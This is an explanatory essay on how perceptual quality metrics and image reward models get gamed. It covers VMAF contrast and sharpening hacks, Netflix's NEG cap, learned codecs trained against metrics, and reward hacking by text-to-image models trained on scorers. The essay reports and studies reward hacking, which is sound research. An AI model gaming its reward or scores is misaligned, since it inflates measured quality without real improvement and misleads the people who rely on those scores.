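# What the history of gamed perceptual quality metrics predicts for vision-language reward models

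## What are perceptual metrics and image reward models, and what counts as gaming one?

A perceptual metric is a formula or program that scores an image or video, and the score is meant to predict how good it looks to people. VMAF, for example, is a metric that Netflix fits to viewers' ratings. In *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*, Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues (2021) applied ordinary tone, contrast and sharpening filters to six videos and raised their VMAF scores by 46% on average. When 114 viewers compared the versions in pairs, they chose the original over a filtered version 58.3% of the time.

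Engineers accept this risk because testing every change to a video encoder (the software that compresses video) on a panel of viewers takes too much time and money. They track a score instead and bring in viewers occasionally. People who build learned image codecs and super-resolution networks, which enlarge small pictures, work the same way, as do, more recently, people who tune text-to-image models. All of them rely on a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for human judgement of images. In text-to-image work, the scorer is usually called a reward model, because a generative model is trained to raise its output.

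### Scores that compare a picture with its original

A full-reference metric compares a processed image with the original it came from. The simplest is mean squared error. If the original has N pixel values x₁, x₂ and so on, and the processed copy has y₁, y₂ and so on, then

MSE = (1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, turned over so that higher is better:

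PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(L² / MSE)

Here L is the largest value a pixel can take, 255 in an ordinary 8-bit image. Halving the squared error adds about 3 decibels.

MSE and PSNR treat every pixel by itself, so they can give the same score to images of very different quality. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, altered a photograph of boats in five ways, adjusting the strength of each change until the MSE was 210, a PSNR of about 24.9 decibels. Brightening the whole picture or stretching its contrast did little harm, but blur and heavy JPEG compression permanently destroyed detail.

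Their alternative, the structural similarity index or SSIM, compares small patches instead of single pixels. It has three parts: one compares the patches' average brightness, one their contrast, and one the pattern that remains after both have been evened out. Write μ₁ and μ₂ for the mean pixel values of the two patches, σ₁ and σ₂ for their standard deviations, and σ₁₂ for the covariance between them. Multiplying the three parts together, in the usual version, gives

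SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂)] / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)]

The small constants c₁ and c₂ keep the fraction stable when a patch is nearly black or nearly flat. The index reaches 1 only when the patches are identical. The score for a whole image is the average over its patches. For the boats image, the brightened copy scored 0.99 and the contrast-stretched copy 0.92, while the blurred copy scored 0.71 and the JPEG copy 0.69.

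MS-SSIM extends SSIM by comparing contrast and pattern at several resolutions and multiplying the results. LPIPS passes both images through a neural network trained to recognise objects and measures a weighted distance between their internal activations.

A learned metric takes its parameters from human ratings or from a trained neural network, and LPIPS uses both. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) kept the recognition network fixed and fitted only the weights on its channels to human choices. The VGG network has 1,472 of these weights. VMAF is a simpler learned metric.

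A no-reference metric uses only the processed image. NIQE, for example, measures how far the statistics of the image's patches lie from those of natural photographs. Not needing an original is convenient, but it means the metric can't be used to check whether the output matches the original. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (Yang, Mandt and Theis, 2023) illustrates this with a compressor that ignores its input and always returns the same beautiful picture. This compressor would need no bits and would still do well on any no-reference metric.

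### Scores for pictures made from text

A text-to-image model has no original to copy, so its scorer receives the picture and usually the prompt. Many such scorers grew out of CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and texts into lists of numbers in one shared space. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), CLIP was trained on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. Each training step takes a batch of N image-text pairs and computes the similarity of every image to every text, measured as the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers. Training then raises the similarities of the N true pairs and lowers those of the other N² − N combinations.

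So CLIP learns which caption goes with which picture. Its training objective doesn't account for how well made the picture is, except when a caption mentions it.

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned this similarity into a metric. With v for the image's numbers and c for the caption's,

CLIPScore = 2.5 · max(cos(c, v), 0)

The factor of 2.5 only rescales the score, spreading the cosines that Hessel and colleagues observed, which ran from about zero to about 0.4, over the range from 0 to 1. They designed CLIPScore to grade captions for a given image, and all their tests have that form. Text-to-image tuning holds the text fixed and changes the image, and good results on captions don't automatically carry over to that task. When CLIPScore compared two human-written captions, one of them wrong, it agreed with human raters 99.3% of the time. When both captions were correct,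 agreement fell to 56.5%, with 50% being chance, so the score may be unreliable for telling good from slightly better. Hessel and colleagues nevertheless suggested, as future work, using it as a reinforcement-learning reward for captioning models.

An aesthetic predictor estimates how highly people would rate an image's looks, without using any text. LAION, the organisation behind several large open image datasets, collected 4,000 images rated from 0 to 10 and fitted a linear model that predicts the rating from an image's CLIP embedding. A later version has five layers, but IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch* has the nonlinear steps between them commented out, and outside training five linear layers are equivalent to one. The predictor is therefore a weighted sum of the few hundred numbers in the embedding. Moving an embedding in one fixed direction raises the score,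 whatever the image shows.

Preference scorers learn from choices instead of ratings. A person sees two images for the same prompt and picks one, and the scorer has to assign numbers that explain the pick. The standard link between the numbers and the picks is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in the 1950s to rank competitors from the results of paired contests. If image A has score r(A) and image B has score r(B), the model puts the chance that a person chooses A at

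P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the choice people in fact made:

loss = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))]

The loss pushes the chosen image's score above the other image's score, strongly when the scores are in the wrong order and very little once the chosen image is well ahead. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every image's score would change nothing. A preference score therefore has no natural zero and no level that means "good". The data also constrain the score only on images like those that people compared.

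*ImageReward* (2023) trained a scorer of this kind on 137,000 comparisons by experts. PickScore, from *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), and HPS, another widely used scorer, are both versions of CLIP trained further on users' choices between generated images. The older field of perceptual metrics uses the same statistics. For example, Siniukov and colleagues ranked their filters by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to their viewers' votes.

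The newest scorers are multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish several ways of getting a number out of one. The model can write a score as text, or its developers can add an output layer that produces a number directly. It is also possible to ask a question and read off the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers. Hong and colleagues do this in a scorer of their own, which asks whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. Its score is

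score = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" 0.2, the image scores 0.75. A yes-or-no question therefore produces a graded score that can reflect small changes to an image.

### How researchers check a scorer

Researchers usually judge whether a scorer works by how well it agrees with people on a fixed set of images. The older way of collecting human judgements is the opinion score, an average of people's ratings. Wang and colleagues compressed 29 photographs to various degrees to make 344 test images, and had 13 to 25 people rate each one on a scale from "Bad" to "Excellent". Some people rate more harshly than others, so they rescaled each person's ratings by that person's own average and spread before averaging them across people.

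People using a rating scale have to apply their own standard consistently over hundreds of pictures. Forced choice is easier because they only have to say which of two versions is better, or which is closer to an original. Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements on small image patches, most of them forced choices. Averaged over their six test sets, two people made the same choice 73.9% of the time. Distances based on recognition networks, before any fitting to human choices, agreed with people 67% to 69% of the time. SSIM agreed 63.1% of the time, slightly behind plain squared error at 63.2%.

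A scorer can exceed a human agreement rate like that 73.9% without finer perception than people have, just by picking the majority's choice more consistently than individuals do. Suppose four people in five prefer the left image. Two people drawn at random from this group will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, while a scorer that always picks the majority's choice will agree with 80% of them. This probably accounts for at least part of a result in *Pick-a-Pic*, where PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy and humans with 68.0%. Plain CLIP reached 60.8% on that test and the aesthetic predictor 56.8%.

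When the human data are ratings, researchers mostly report a rank correlation, which ignores the size of the scores and looks only at their order. Spearman's version lists the n images once by score and once by human rating, takes the difference dᵢ between image i's two places, and computes (when there are no ties)

ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's version, τ, is the number of image pairs the scorer puts in the right order minus the number it puts in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Both run from −1 to 1. Without ties, a τ of 0.5 means that three pairs in four are in the right order. On one set of expert caption ratings, CLIPScore reached 0.512, while the best-known older caption metrics, which need human-written captions for comparison, scored 0.45 or below. That result was enough to make CLIPScore a standard tool, even though it still puts many pairs in the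 wrong order.

All of these tests measure how well a scorer ranks existing images, but a scorer used as a training target must meet a much stricter standard. A rank correlation averages over images chosen in advance, so a few large errors barely affect it. Optimisation creates new images and moves towards those with the highest scores, including any that the scorer rates far too highly. For this reason, Yang and colleagues hold that a metric used as a target in compression must give sensible values for every conceivable distortion and have no blind spots, which are visible changes to an image that barely affect its score.

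In *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) started with either pure noise or a JPEG-compressed copy of a photograph, and changed it step by step to bring it as close to the photograph as possible according to a given metric. They did this with 17 full-reference metrics, and the score improved greatly in every case. Optimizing MS-SSIM and a few others recovered the photograph. With many of the rest, the final image looked worse than the starting image, often with artefacts peculiar to the metric.

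They attribute the failures to metrics that discard information. Such a metric reduces each image to a set of features, and very different images can have the same features. The distance to the photograph can then shrink to almost nothing while the image is still badly distorted. The metrics that passed keep different images distinct, so only the photograph itself has distance zero. Two of the metrics that failed the screening, DeepIQA and PieAPP, are neural networks of the kind that had the best results on the standard rating databases, so success at ranking images did little to predict whether a metric would work as an optimization target.

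### Three ways to put pressure on a score

The crudest way to raise a score is to try many settings and keep the best. In *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion* (2019), Zvezdakova and colleagues tuned a sharpening filter and a contrast filter with a genetic algorithm, which creates new settings by combining and altering the most successful earlier ones. For one video, it found contrast settings that raised VMAF from 68 to 74 while SSIM fell only from 0.88 to 0.86. This kind of search needs only the metric's output, but it is limited by the number of parameters it can adjust, since a filter with two parameters can change a picture only in limited ways. Generating several images for one prompt and keeping the highest-scoring one is the same kind of search, and *Pick-a-Pic* proposes using PickScore for it.

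If the scorer is differentiable, there is no need for trial and error, because calculus gives the direction in which the score rises fastest. Let θ stand for the parameters of an image generator, x for the image it makes, r for the score and η for a small step size. The basic update is

θ ← θ + η · (∂r/∂x) · (∂x/∂θ)

The first factor is the effect of each pixel on the score, and the second is the effect of each parameter on the pixels. Text-to-image diffusion models start from random noise and remove it over many steps, so computing the second factor means sending the gradient back through those steps. ReFL, the training method in *ImageReward*, stops at a random late step, estimates the finished image from there, and sends the gradient back through only that step. DRaFT sends it back through all the steps or the last few.

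Image quality researchers have long followed the gradients of metrics, at first as a diagnostic. Wang and colleagues took a noisy image with an SSIM of 0.30 and moved it up and down the SSIM gradient while holding its MSE constant. They got one image at 0.93, with the local structure of the original well preserved, and another at −0.54, with the contrast reversed in places. Researchers can also estimate a gradient when they have no usable formula for it. Siniukov and colleagues slightly changed each number in a small filter, recomputed VMAF after each change, and used the differences in score to decide which direction to adjust the filter.

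Reinforcement learning needs no gradient from the scorer. The model makes a number of images, the scorer rates them, and the update makes the steps that led to high-scoring images more likely and the others less likely. Take n images, let sᵢₜ be the denoising step t of image i, and let p(sᵢₜ) be the probability that the model gave to that step. Then the basic update is

θ ← θ + η · (1/n) Σᵢ Aᵢ Σₜ ∇ log p(sᵢₜ)

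where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. In the plainest form of DDPO, an early method of this type for diffusion models, Aᵢ is simply the score of image i. Flow-GRPO makes a group of images for the same prompt and uses

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

so that an image counts as good only by comparison with its siblings. Practical versions also limit the size of each update, and Flow-GRPO adds a KL penalty, a term that charges the model for drifting from the version it started as. One side effect of dividing by the standard deviation is that when all the images in a group score nearly alike, differences too small to mean anything still produce a full-sized push.

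Since only the finished score enters the formula, anything that returns a number can be the reward. Hong and colleagues list object detectors, preference scorers and language-model judges among the rewards already in use. They also mention an earlier hypothesis that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to exploit a reward because they have direct access to its gradient. That is plausible, but reinforcement learning can at most reduce the exploitation, since distorted and duplicated objects appeared under every reward Hong and colleagues tried in their own reinforcement-learning runs.

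### Gaming

Gaming a score means raising it, on purpose or not, without a matching gain in what it is meant to measure, which for images is human judgement. Reward hacking is gaming by a model trained on the score.

The definition leaves out intention because intention makes no difference to the picture. Zvezdakova and colleagues worried that a company could tune its encoder to VMAF and win a public comparison it did not deserve. A diffusion model has no intentions, but training will push it toward garish colours if they raise the score, even if its developers don't want them. In both cases the score rises without a matching improvement in quality, and an outsider who sees only the score cannot tell this from a real improvement.

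Some researchers use a stricter definition. Hong and colleagues, for example, count something as reward hacking only if performance on the true objective gets worse. The filtered videos at the start would be a doubtful case under that definition, since Siniukov and colleagues took the 58.3% to mean that viewers mostly could not tell the versions apart. But a 46% rise in the score should have meant a visible improvement, and anyone using VMAF to choose between encoders would have chosen wrongly. A higher score without a corresponding improvement in quality is enough to count as gaming.

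The way researchers validate a metric defines what a "matching" gain would be. Wang and colleagues, like many after them, fitted a curve that converts a metric's values into opinion scores. The curve predicts how much viewers' opinions should improve when the metric rises by a given amount. A metric is gamed when opinions improve by less than that, even if they do improve. Of the versions that Siniukov and colleagues showed to viewers, the viewers gave the highest marks to one made with a tone-mapping filter, which redistributes light and dark across the frame. They liked it better than the original, so part of its higher VMAF score reflected a real improvement. The score alone can't show how large that part was.

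## How did video encoders gain points on PSNR, SSIM and VMAF without looking better?

A video encoder makes a very large number of small choices. For every block of pixels it can spend more bits and keep more detail, or spend fewer and lose some. The standard rule is to take the option with the lowest cost

J = D + λR

Here R is the number of bits, D is the damage to the block, and λ is the most damage the encoder will add to save one bit. The developers choose how to measure D. If they use squared error, the encoder gets the highest PSNR it can for its bitrate (the number of bits it uses per second of video).

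### Tuning for PSNR and SSIM

x264 and x265 are widely used open-source encoders for the H.264 and H.265 video standards. By default they don't use plain squared error, and film grain shows why. Suppose a patch of sky has grain that varies around its average brightness with variance σ². The encoder can smooth the grain away, which gives a mean squared error of σ². Or it can keep grain of the same strength with the specks in different places. The variances of two unrelated patterns add, so the error is now 2σ² and the PSNR is 3 decibels lower. Yet the grainy patch looks more like the original film.

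The psychovisual options in x264 add a penalty to D when a block loses texture, which favours the grainy patch. Adaptive quantisation moves bits from busy areas, where errors are hard to see, to smooth areas, where they are obvious. Both lower PSNR, and the setting "tune psnr" turns both off. "Tune ssim" turns off the psychovisual options but keeps adaptive quantisation. SSIM divides by the variances of the patches, so it also weights errors more heavily in smooth areas.

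Encoder developers openly discussed tuning for metrics. In May 2010 Jirka Klaue told x264's mailing list that he had compared x264 with VP8, a format Google had just released, on PSNR and SSIM. In *VP8 versus x264*, the x264 developer Garrett-Glaser (2010) advised him to turn off the psychovisual options in both encoders and use the tuning mode that matched each metric. He added that VP8 was tuned for PSNR by default. Comparing the two encoders at their default settings would therefore have given VP8 a PSNR advantage unrelated to how well it compressed.

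Klaue asked for an example of a video that looks better at a lower PSNR. Garrett-Glaser answered that any video looks much better and scores much lower when encoded without "tune psnr". He offered no viewer ratings, but Siniukov and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Chilukamari, Kannangara and Maxwell in which blurring a video before encoding lowered its PSNR and improved viewers' opinion of it.

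Following Garrett-Glaser's advice makes the comparison fair, but both encoders then run in a mode that few people would choose for watching. It also requires knowing what each encoder does. *Objective video quality metrics application to video codecs comparisons* (Antsiferova, Yakovenko and colleagues, 2021) points out that x264 and x265 publish their tuning modes, while many commercial encoders may have hidden ones. It also mentions a viewer test at Moscow State University in which "tune ssim" improved both SSIM and visual quality. Tuning to a metric is therefore gaming only when the metric and the viewers disagree about the particular change.

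According to Streaming Learning Center's *SVT-AV1 and Libaom Tune for PSNR by Default*, two open-source encoders for AV1, a newer video standard, have kept PSNR as their default target. SVT-AV1's developers introduced a visual-quality mode in *Add a VQ mode*, but left the PSNR mode as the default. The visual-quality mode smooths noisy video less and switches off one of the clean-up filters.

### How a copy can outscore its original

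PSNR and SSIM are highest when the copy is identical to the original, which limits how much an encoder can gain by tuning for them. VMAF lacks this limit because it can score an altered copy higher than an identical one.

VMAF computes six numbers for each frame. Four are values of visual information fidelity (VIF) at different image scales, the fifth measures loss of detail, and the sixth measures motion. VMAF combines them into one score using support vector regression, a statistical method that predicts a new frame's score from its similarity to stored training examples. Netflix fitted the regression to viewers' opinion scores.

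VIF describes each patch of the processed image as the original patch multiplied by a gain g, plus unrelated noise. Write σ₁² and σ₂² for the variances of the original and processed patches, and σ₁₂ for the covariance between them. The best-fitting gain g and noise variance v are

g = σ₁₂ / σ₁²

v = σ₂² − g · σ₁₂

VIF then estimates how much information about the original a viewer could get from the copy, and divides this by the amount the viewer could get from the original itself:

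VIF = Σ log₂(1 + g²σ₁² / (v + n)) / Σ log₂(1 + σ₁² / n)

The sums run over all patches, and n is the noise that the model assumes in human vision. For an identical copy, g is 1 and v is 0, so VIF is exactly 1. Compression and downsizing blur the picture. This blur pushes g below 1 and v above 0, which lowers VIF (Li, Netflix, 2020, *On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations*).

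Li then considers multiplying the whole image by 1.5. The covariance becomes 1.5σ₁² and the variance of the copy becomes 2.25σ₁², so g = 1.5 and v = 2.25σ₁² − 1.5 · 1.5σ₁² = 0. Because the estimated noise is zero and the gain is above 1, VIF rises above 1. If σ₁² is three times n in every patch, VIF is log₂(7.75) / log₂(4), or about 1.48. If σ₁² is fifteen times n, VIF is about 1.28, so VIF rises more for faint detail. The same change lowers SSIM. Without the small constants, its contrast-and-pattern factor becomes 2 · 1.5 / (1 + 1.5²), or 0.92.

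VIF's bonus for extra contrast makes some sense, since contrast makes faint detail easier to see. But the formula doesn't account for when there is too much of it. Tripling the contrast would raise the score more than multiplying it by 1.5, at least until pixels reached pure black or white.

The detail-loss feature has a similar loophole, which its designers created deliberately. The feature splits both images into wavelet coefficients, numbers that give the strength of vertical, horizontal and diagonal detail at each place and at four scales. Let O be a coefficient in the original and T the matching one in the copy. The feature counts as surviving detail

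R = clip(T / O) · O

where "clip" keeps the ratio between 0 and 1. If O is 10 and T is 7, then R is 7 and the copy has lost 3 units of detail. If T is 14, R stays at 10, and the extra 4 units go into a separate account of added impairments. The final value is roughly the total of R divided by the total of O, after adjustments for what people can see. So far it can't exceed 1.

The exception is for contrast enhancement. At each place, the feature converts the ratio of the vertical to the horizontal coefficient into an angle. If the copy's angle is within 1° of the original's, the feature treats the change as added contrast and sets R = T. Multiplying an image by 1.5 scales both coefficients equally, so the angle doesn't change. A coefficient of 10 becomes 15, all 15 count as surviving detail, and the feature rises above 1. Li notes that sharpening and histogram equalisation, which spreads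 pixel values more evenly over the available range, act like contrast changes that vary from place to place. They can therefore trigger the rule too.

VMAF also lacks a separate measure of added impairments, although the method it took its detail-loss feature from includes one. Netflix designed VMAF for compressed and scaled film and television, and compression and scaling normally keep VIF and the detail-loss feature at or below 1. The training examples probably contained few higher values, which would have left the regression little evidence about how to score them.

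### Filters that raised VMAF

While testing VMAF for codec comparisons, Zvezdakova and colleagues noticed that it reacted to contrast. They applied two filters, histogram equalisation and the unsharp mask, to four high-definition videos, which they compressed with x264 at 3 megabits per second. The unsharp mask sharpens a picture by subtracting a blurred copy from it and adding part of the difference back. Whether they filtered the videos before or after compression made no significant difference.

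A mild unsharp mask raised the VMAF score of a flat-coloured time-lapse of a bay, though the frames looked equivalent to the researchers before and after. Sharpening did not help a second video of a running crowd, but equalisation raised its VMAF a little at some cost in SSIM. The researchers concluded that low-contrast footage can gain VMAF without losing SSIM, while high-contrast footage loses a little SSIM. This is consistent with the larger bonus VIF gives to faint detail. They did not run a viewer test, so the experiment showed that VMAF and SSIM disagreed, but not which one better matched viewers' judgments.

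Google's engineers then built the same kind of filter into libaom, the reference encoder for AV1. Its VMAF mode uses VMAF to guide the encoder's choices, and it can also sharpen each frame before compressing it. In the developers' own results, quoted by Siniukov and colleagues, the encoder reached the same VMAF with 37.91% fewer bits when it sharpened the frames first, and with 4.69% fewer when it didn't. Nearly nine-tenths of the apparent saving therefore came from changing the picture before compression. A new video standard typically saves 30% to 50% over the one before, so in a comparison by VMAF, adding this filter could look like as big an improvement as moving to a new standard.

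The Alliance for Open Media, the industry group behind AV1, includes the sharpening routine in the published source code. *Add and optimize TUNE-VMAF mode* (Khalilkhemakhem and PDX-Runner) describes SVT-AV1's version, which sharpens the brightness channel of every frame without running VMAF during encoding. In effect, the developers worked out in advance which changes raise VMAF scores. The sharpening strength depends on the compression level and the frame's texture, and noisy frames are sharpened less. The mode also limits how much the filter can change any one pixel, to reduce the loss of PSNR.

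Siniukov and colleagues ran the largest test of such filters, on 618 videos that included professional footage, user recordings and computer-generated scenes. They tried tone mapping, several contrast curves, sharpening and two kinds of histogram equalisation, and tuned the settings with a genetic algorithm on the first ten frames of each video. The most effective filter was CLAHE, which equalises contrast region by region, with a limit on how strongly. It raised VMAF by a median of 50.2%, by more than 86.8% on a quarter of the videos, and by 218.8% at most. Even plain histogram equalisation, which has no settings to tune, raised VMAF by at least 37.9% on a quarter of the videos.

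VMAF software normally caps scores at 100, and an untouched video compared with itself scores about 100, so gains of this size are visible only in the uncapped score. In real use, compression lowers the starting score and leaves room for gains below the cap. When Siniukov and colleagues added x265 compression at 2 to 10 megabits per second, the gains persisted and were generally larger at higher bitrates.

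The researchers report that the picture got worse in most videos whose VMAF rose by more than 50 points. Their viewer test supports the general claim that these filters raise VMAF far more than they improve the picture, but it used only six videos, which is too few to show how often a given filter makes the picture worse.

### Netflix's cap on enhancement gain

Netflix responded in July 2020 with a mode called NEG, for "no enhancement gain", which removes from the VMAF score any gain from contrast or detail beyond what the original had. Li explains in the memo that people who compare codecs usually want to know how well each one compresses, and that it is hard to separate an encoder from any filter it applies first, especially when the encoder is proprietary.

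For VIF the repair is a single line:

g = min(g, 1)

A patch with a gain of 1.5 now counts as if its gain were 1. Gains below 1, which compression normally produces, don't change. In the detail-loss feature, NEG caps R at O, even where the contrast rule applies. In the earlier example, this brings R back down from 15 to 10.

Li tried both versions on the first frame of Akiyo, a small standard test video, with the cut-off at 100 disabled.

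| First frame of Akiyo | Default VMAF | VMAF NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Original compared with itself | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Histogram-equalised | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Encoded with libaom | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| Encoded with libaom's VMAF mode | 104.8 | 87.7 |

With default VMAF, the VMAF-tuned encode scores 9.7 points higher than the ordinary one, and higher than the original video does when compared with itself. If scores are capped at 100, a user would see 100 for the tuned encode and 95.1 for the ordinary one, and might take the tuned encode for a perfect copy. With VMAF's NEG mode, the tuned encode scores 5.7 points lower than the ordinary one.

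At the finest scale, VIF was worse for the tuned encode than for the ordinary one, 0.71 against 0.80, and it differed much less at the other scales. The detail-loss feature was higher for the tuned encode, 1.04 against 0.99. Almost all of the tuned encode's lead therefore came through the contrast rule, and capping VIF's gain alone would not have removed it. With both caps on, the detail-loss feature drops to 0.96 for the tuned encode and stays near 0.99 for the ordinary one. Li held the encoder's quality setting constant, not the file size. Because the example is a single frame, it explains how the ranking reverses but can't show how often that happens.

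Li also tested whether the cap made VMAF worse at predicting viewers' opinions. He used two sets of videos with opinion scores, one with compression and scaling and the other with compression alone. VMAF's correlation with the opinion scores did not change, although VMAF scores typically fell by 1 to 3 points. Li took this as evidence that the cap was harmless for ordinary use.

On these videos, the default and repaired versions correlated equally well with viewers' ratings, but their scores differed by tens of points on a sharpened or equalised frame. A test set of ordinary compressed video contained almost nothing that would push the features above 1, so it couldn't have revealed the loophole, however many viewers had rated the videos. Zvezdakova and colleagues found the problem by changing videos in ways that the usual test sets did not cover.

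### What the cap did not prevent

An encoder can still raise its NEG score by enhancing the video before compression, but only up to the point where the result matches the original. Suppose compression reduces the contrast of fine detail so that g is 0.8. An encoder that first multiplies this contrast by 1.25 can bring g back to about 1 without reaching the cap. This is partly a real improvement, since it restores detail that compression would have weakened, but it also means that a filter still affects a score that is supposed to measure compression alone.

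This may be how Siniukov and colleagues raised NEG scores. They filtered and compressed 22 videos, and the best filter combined sharpening with gamma correction, which brightens or darkens the middle tones. The average gain was 5.93%, and 15 of the videos gained more than 5%. The largest gain was 23.6%. These gains are much smaller than those on default VMAF, but they are still large enough to reverse the ranking of two encoders in a close comparison.

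The filters in these experiments had only a few settings. Fingscheidt, Karabutov and colleagues (2026), in *On Optimizing Image Codecs for VMAF NEG*, attacked NEG much more severely with neural networks, which have far more freedom. A learned image codec has one network that turns a picture into bits and another, the decoder, that turns the bits back into a picture. They continued training only the decoders of three such codecs, with NEG as the measure of damage. For one codec, NEG rose from 79.8 to 85.1 while PSNR fell from 31.6 to 13.9 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 52 brightness levels out of 255. Horizontal lines covered its pictures, and faint echoes, called ringing, appeared beside sharp edges. The other two codecs produced fine checkerboard patterns.

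NEG's formulas may partly explain this, because VIF and the detail-loss feature both ignore the average brightness of a patch. VIF uses variances and covariances, and the detail-loss feature uses only the detail coefficients, so neither feature changes if a decoder adds 50 to every pixel and no pixel reaches the limit. An overall shift in brightness or colour could also explain the results for the TCM codec, whose PSNR fell to 13.6 decibels while its MS-SSIM, which depends mostly on contrast and pattern, was still 0.93. For the first codec, MS-SSIM fell from 0.97 to 0.54, so its decoder must have damaged the detail as well.

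Training the encoder network instead of the decoder did less harm. For the first codec, NEG rose to 82.8 and PSNR fell only to 29.2 decibels. The encoder's output passes through a fixed decoder trained to produce normal pictures, which probably limits the patterns the encoder can create. Within the decoder, most of the damage came from retraining the last layers. In the first codec, retraining just the final block, with about 10,000 of the network's several million parameters, lowered PSNR by 8 decibels.

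Fingscheidt and colleagues also tried a damage term weighted 80% to squared error, 10% to MS-SSIM and 10% to NEG. The decoders kept almost all of their PSNR. For TCM, NEG rose by 0.6 points over a decoder trained on squared error alone, compared with about 2.5 points when NEG was the only target. Most of the larger gain therefore seems to have depended on letting the picture differ more from the original.

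Netflix released VMAF v1, a new generation of the metric, in June 2026, according to the *VMAF* repository. The release notice does not mention the NEG cap, but Fora Soft, a video software company, reports from Netflix's announcement that v1 applies it by default, with no separate model to choose. Fora Soft also reports that v1 drops VIF and introduces a measure of added impairments, a detector for banding (visible steps in smooth gradients), and colour information. If so, v1 directly penalises some of the added patterns that the old detail-loss feature left out.

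Existing tools don't automatically use the new default. Fora Soft found in October 2026 that FFmpeg 9.0, which many engineers use to compute VMAF, still loads the old model, which has no cap, unless the user specifies another.

### When viewers like the enhancement

A cap on enhancement assumes that it should not raise the score, even though viewers sometimes like it. In the memo, Li objects that default VMAF predicts better quality even when sharpening and contrast are overdone, but he accepts that they can improve what people see when applied well. Netflix therefore kept the default version available. It advised using NEG to judge codecs and the default version to judge compression and enhancement together.

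The viewer test by Siniukov and colleagues gives the objection some support. A tone-mapping filter and a combination of gamma correction and sharpening each raised default VMAF by roughly 35 points on average over the six videos, but viewers ranked the tone-mapped version first and the gamma-corrected, sharpened version last. NEG would avoid rewarding the bad filter by excluding gains from extra contrast in both cases, so neither version of VMAF can distinguish the enhancement that viewers want.

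Antsiferova and colleagues found a possible cost of the cap in a much larger set of ratings. They collected about 320,000 responses to 789 encoded streams, made from 28 source videos by encoders from several standards, and checked how well each metric matched the viewers. The default versions of VMAF matched best. NEG was slightly behind, about level with MS-SSIM, and PSNR was last among the metrics that compare a video with its original. Li, by contrast, found that the cap made no difference to the correlation. The reason may be that some of the encoders sharpened the picture a little and viewers liked it, which would not have raised the NEG score, but Antsiferova and colleagues did not test that explanation. They recommend default VMAF for comparing versions of the same encoder, or when it is certain that no encoder in the test inflates its score, though an outsider comparing commercial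 encoders can rarely be certain of that.

Another argument for the cap doesn't depend on what viewers prefer. Netflix mostly streams films and series whose makers chose the contrast and grain on purpose. In an interview on The VideoVerse, Li said that preserving this creative intent was one of Netflix's aims in its work on AV2, the successor to AV1, and that film grain was a top priority. By that standard, a brighter and sharper copy is an error even if most people would pick it. But then NEG measures something different from the original VMAF, which was meant to predict how good a video looks to viewers.

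Siniukov and colleagues concluded from their tone-mapping result that a viewer test can also reward a video that has moved away from its source, because people tend to choose the more beautiful picture. They recommend pairing viewer tests with a full-reference metric to check that the picture is still close to the original.

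## What happened when neural networks were trained directly on image metrics?

Ding and colleagues trained neural networks to optimise 11 image metrics on four image-processing tasks. They first screened 17 metrics with the recovery test described earlier, which checks whether an optimiser can recover the original photograph from noise or a JPEG copy.

### Different images with the same score

All 17 scores improved in the recovery test, but optimizing for only some of the metrics recovered the original photograph. These included MS-SSIM, PAMSE (a variant of squared error), NLPD (which compares images after steps modelled on early vision) and DISTS. DISTS resembles LPIPS but tolerates a change of texture, such as one patch of grass in place of another.

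The metrics that passed use injective mappings, which never give two different images the same features. Averaging neighbouring pixels is not injective, because the pairs (10, 30) and (20, 20) both average to 20. A metric that compares only such averages gives a distance of zero between these two pairs.

Ding and colleagues call the metrics that failed "surjective", though strictly that means a mapping reaches every possible output, and such a mapping can also be injective. The metrics failed because they map many images to the same features, which is unavoidable when a network condenses an image into fewer numbers than it has pixels. GTI-CNN, one of these metrics, condenses the image in four stages, each of which discards part of the previous result. Its designers wanted it to ignore small shifts and rotations, but it also lost a lot of other information.

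GMSD, a fast and popular metric, shows how different two images with the same score can be. At each pixel it measures how steeply the brightness changes, in the original (a) and in the copy (b). Leaving out a small constant, it then computes the similarity

s = 2ab / (a² + b²)

The final score is the standard deviation of s over the whole image, and zero is the best possible score. If steepness is the difference between neighbouring pixels, a row with the values 10, 20, 10, 20 and so on has a steepness of 10 everywhere. A copy with the values 110, 120, 110, 120 has the same steepness, so every s is 1 and the standard deviation is zero. The copy gets a perfect score although it is 100 levels brighter.

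A copy with the values 10, 40, 10, 40 has differences of 30, so s is 600/1000, or 0.6, at every pixel. That similarity is low, but it is the same everywhere, so its standard deviation is again zero. GMSD therefore gives a copy with three times the contrast the same score as a perfect copy.

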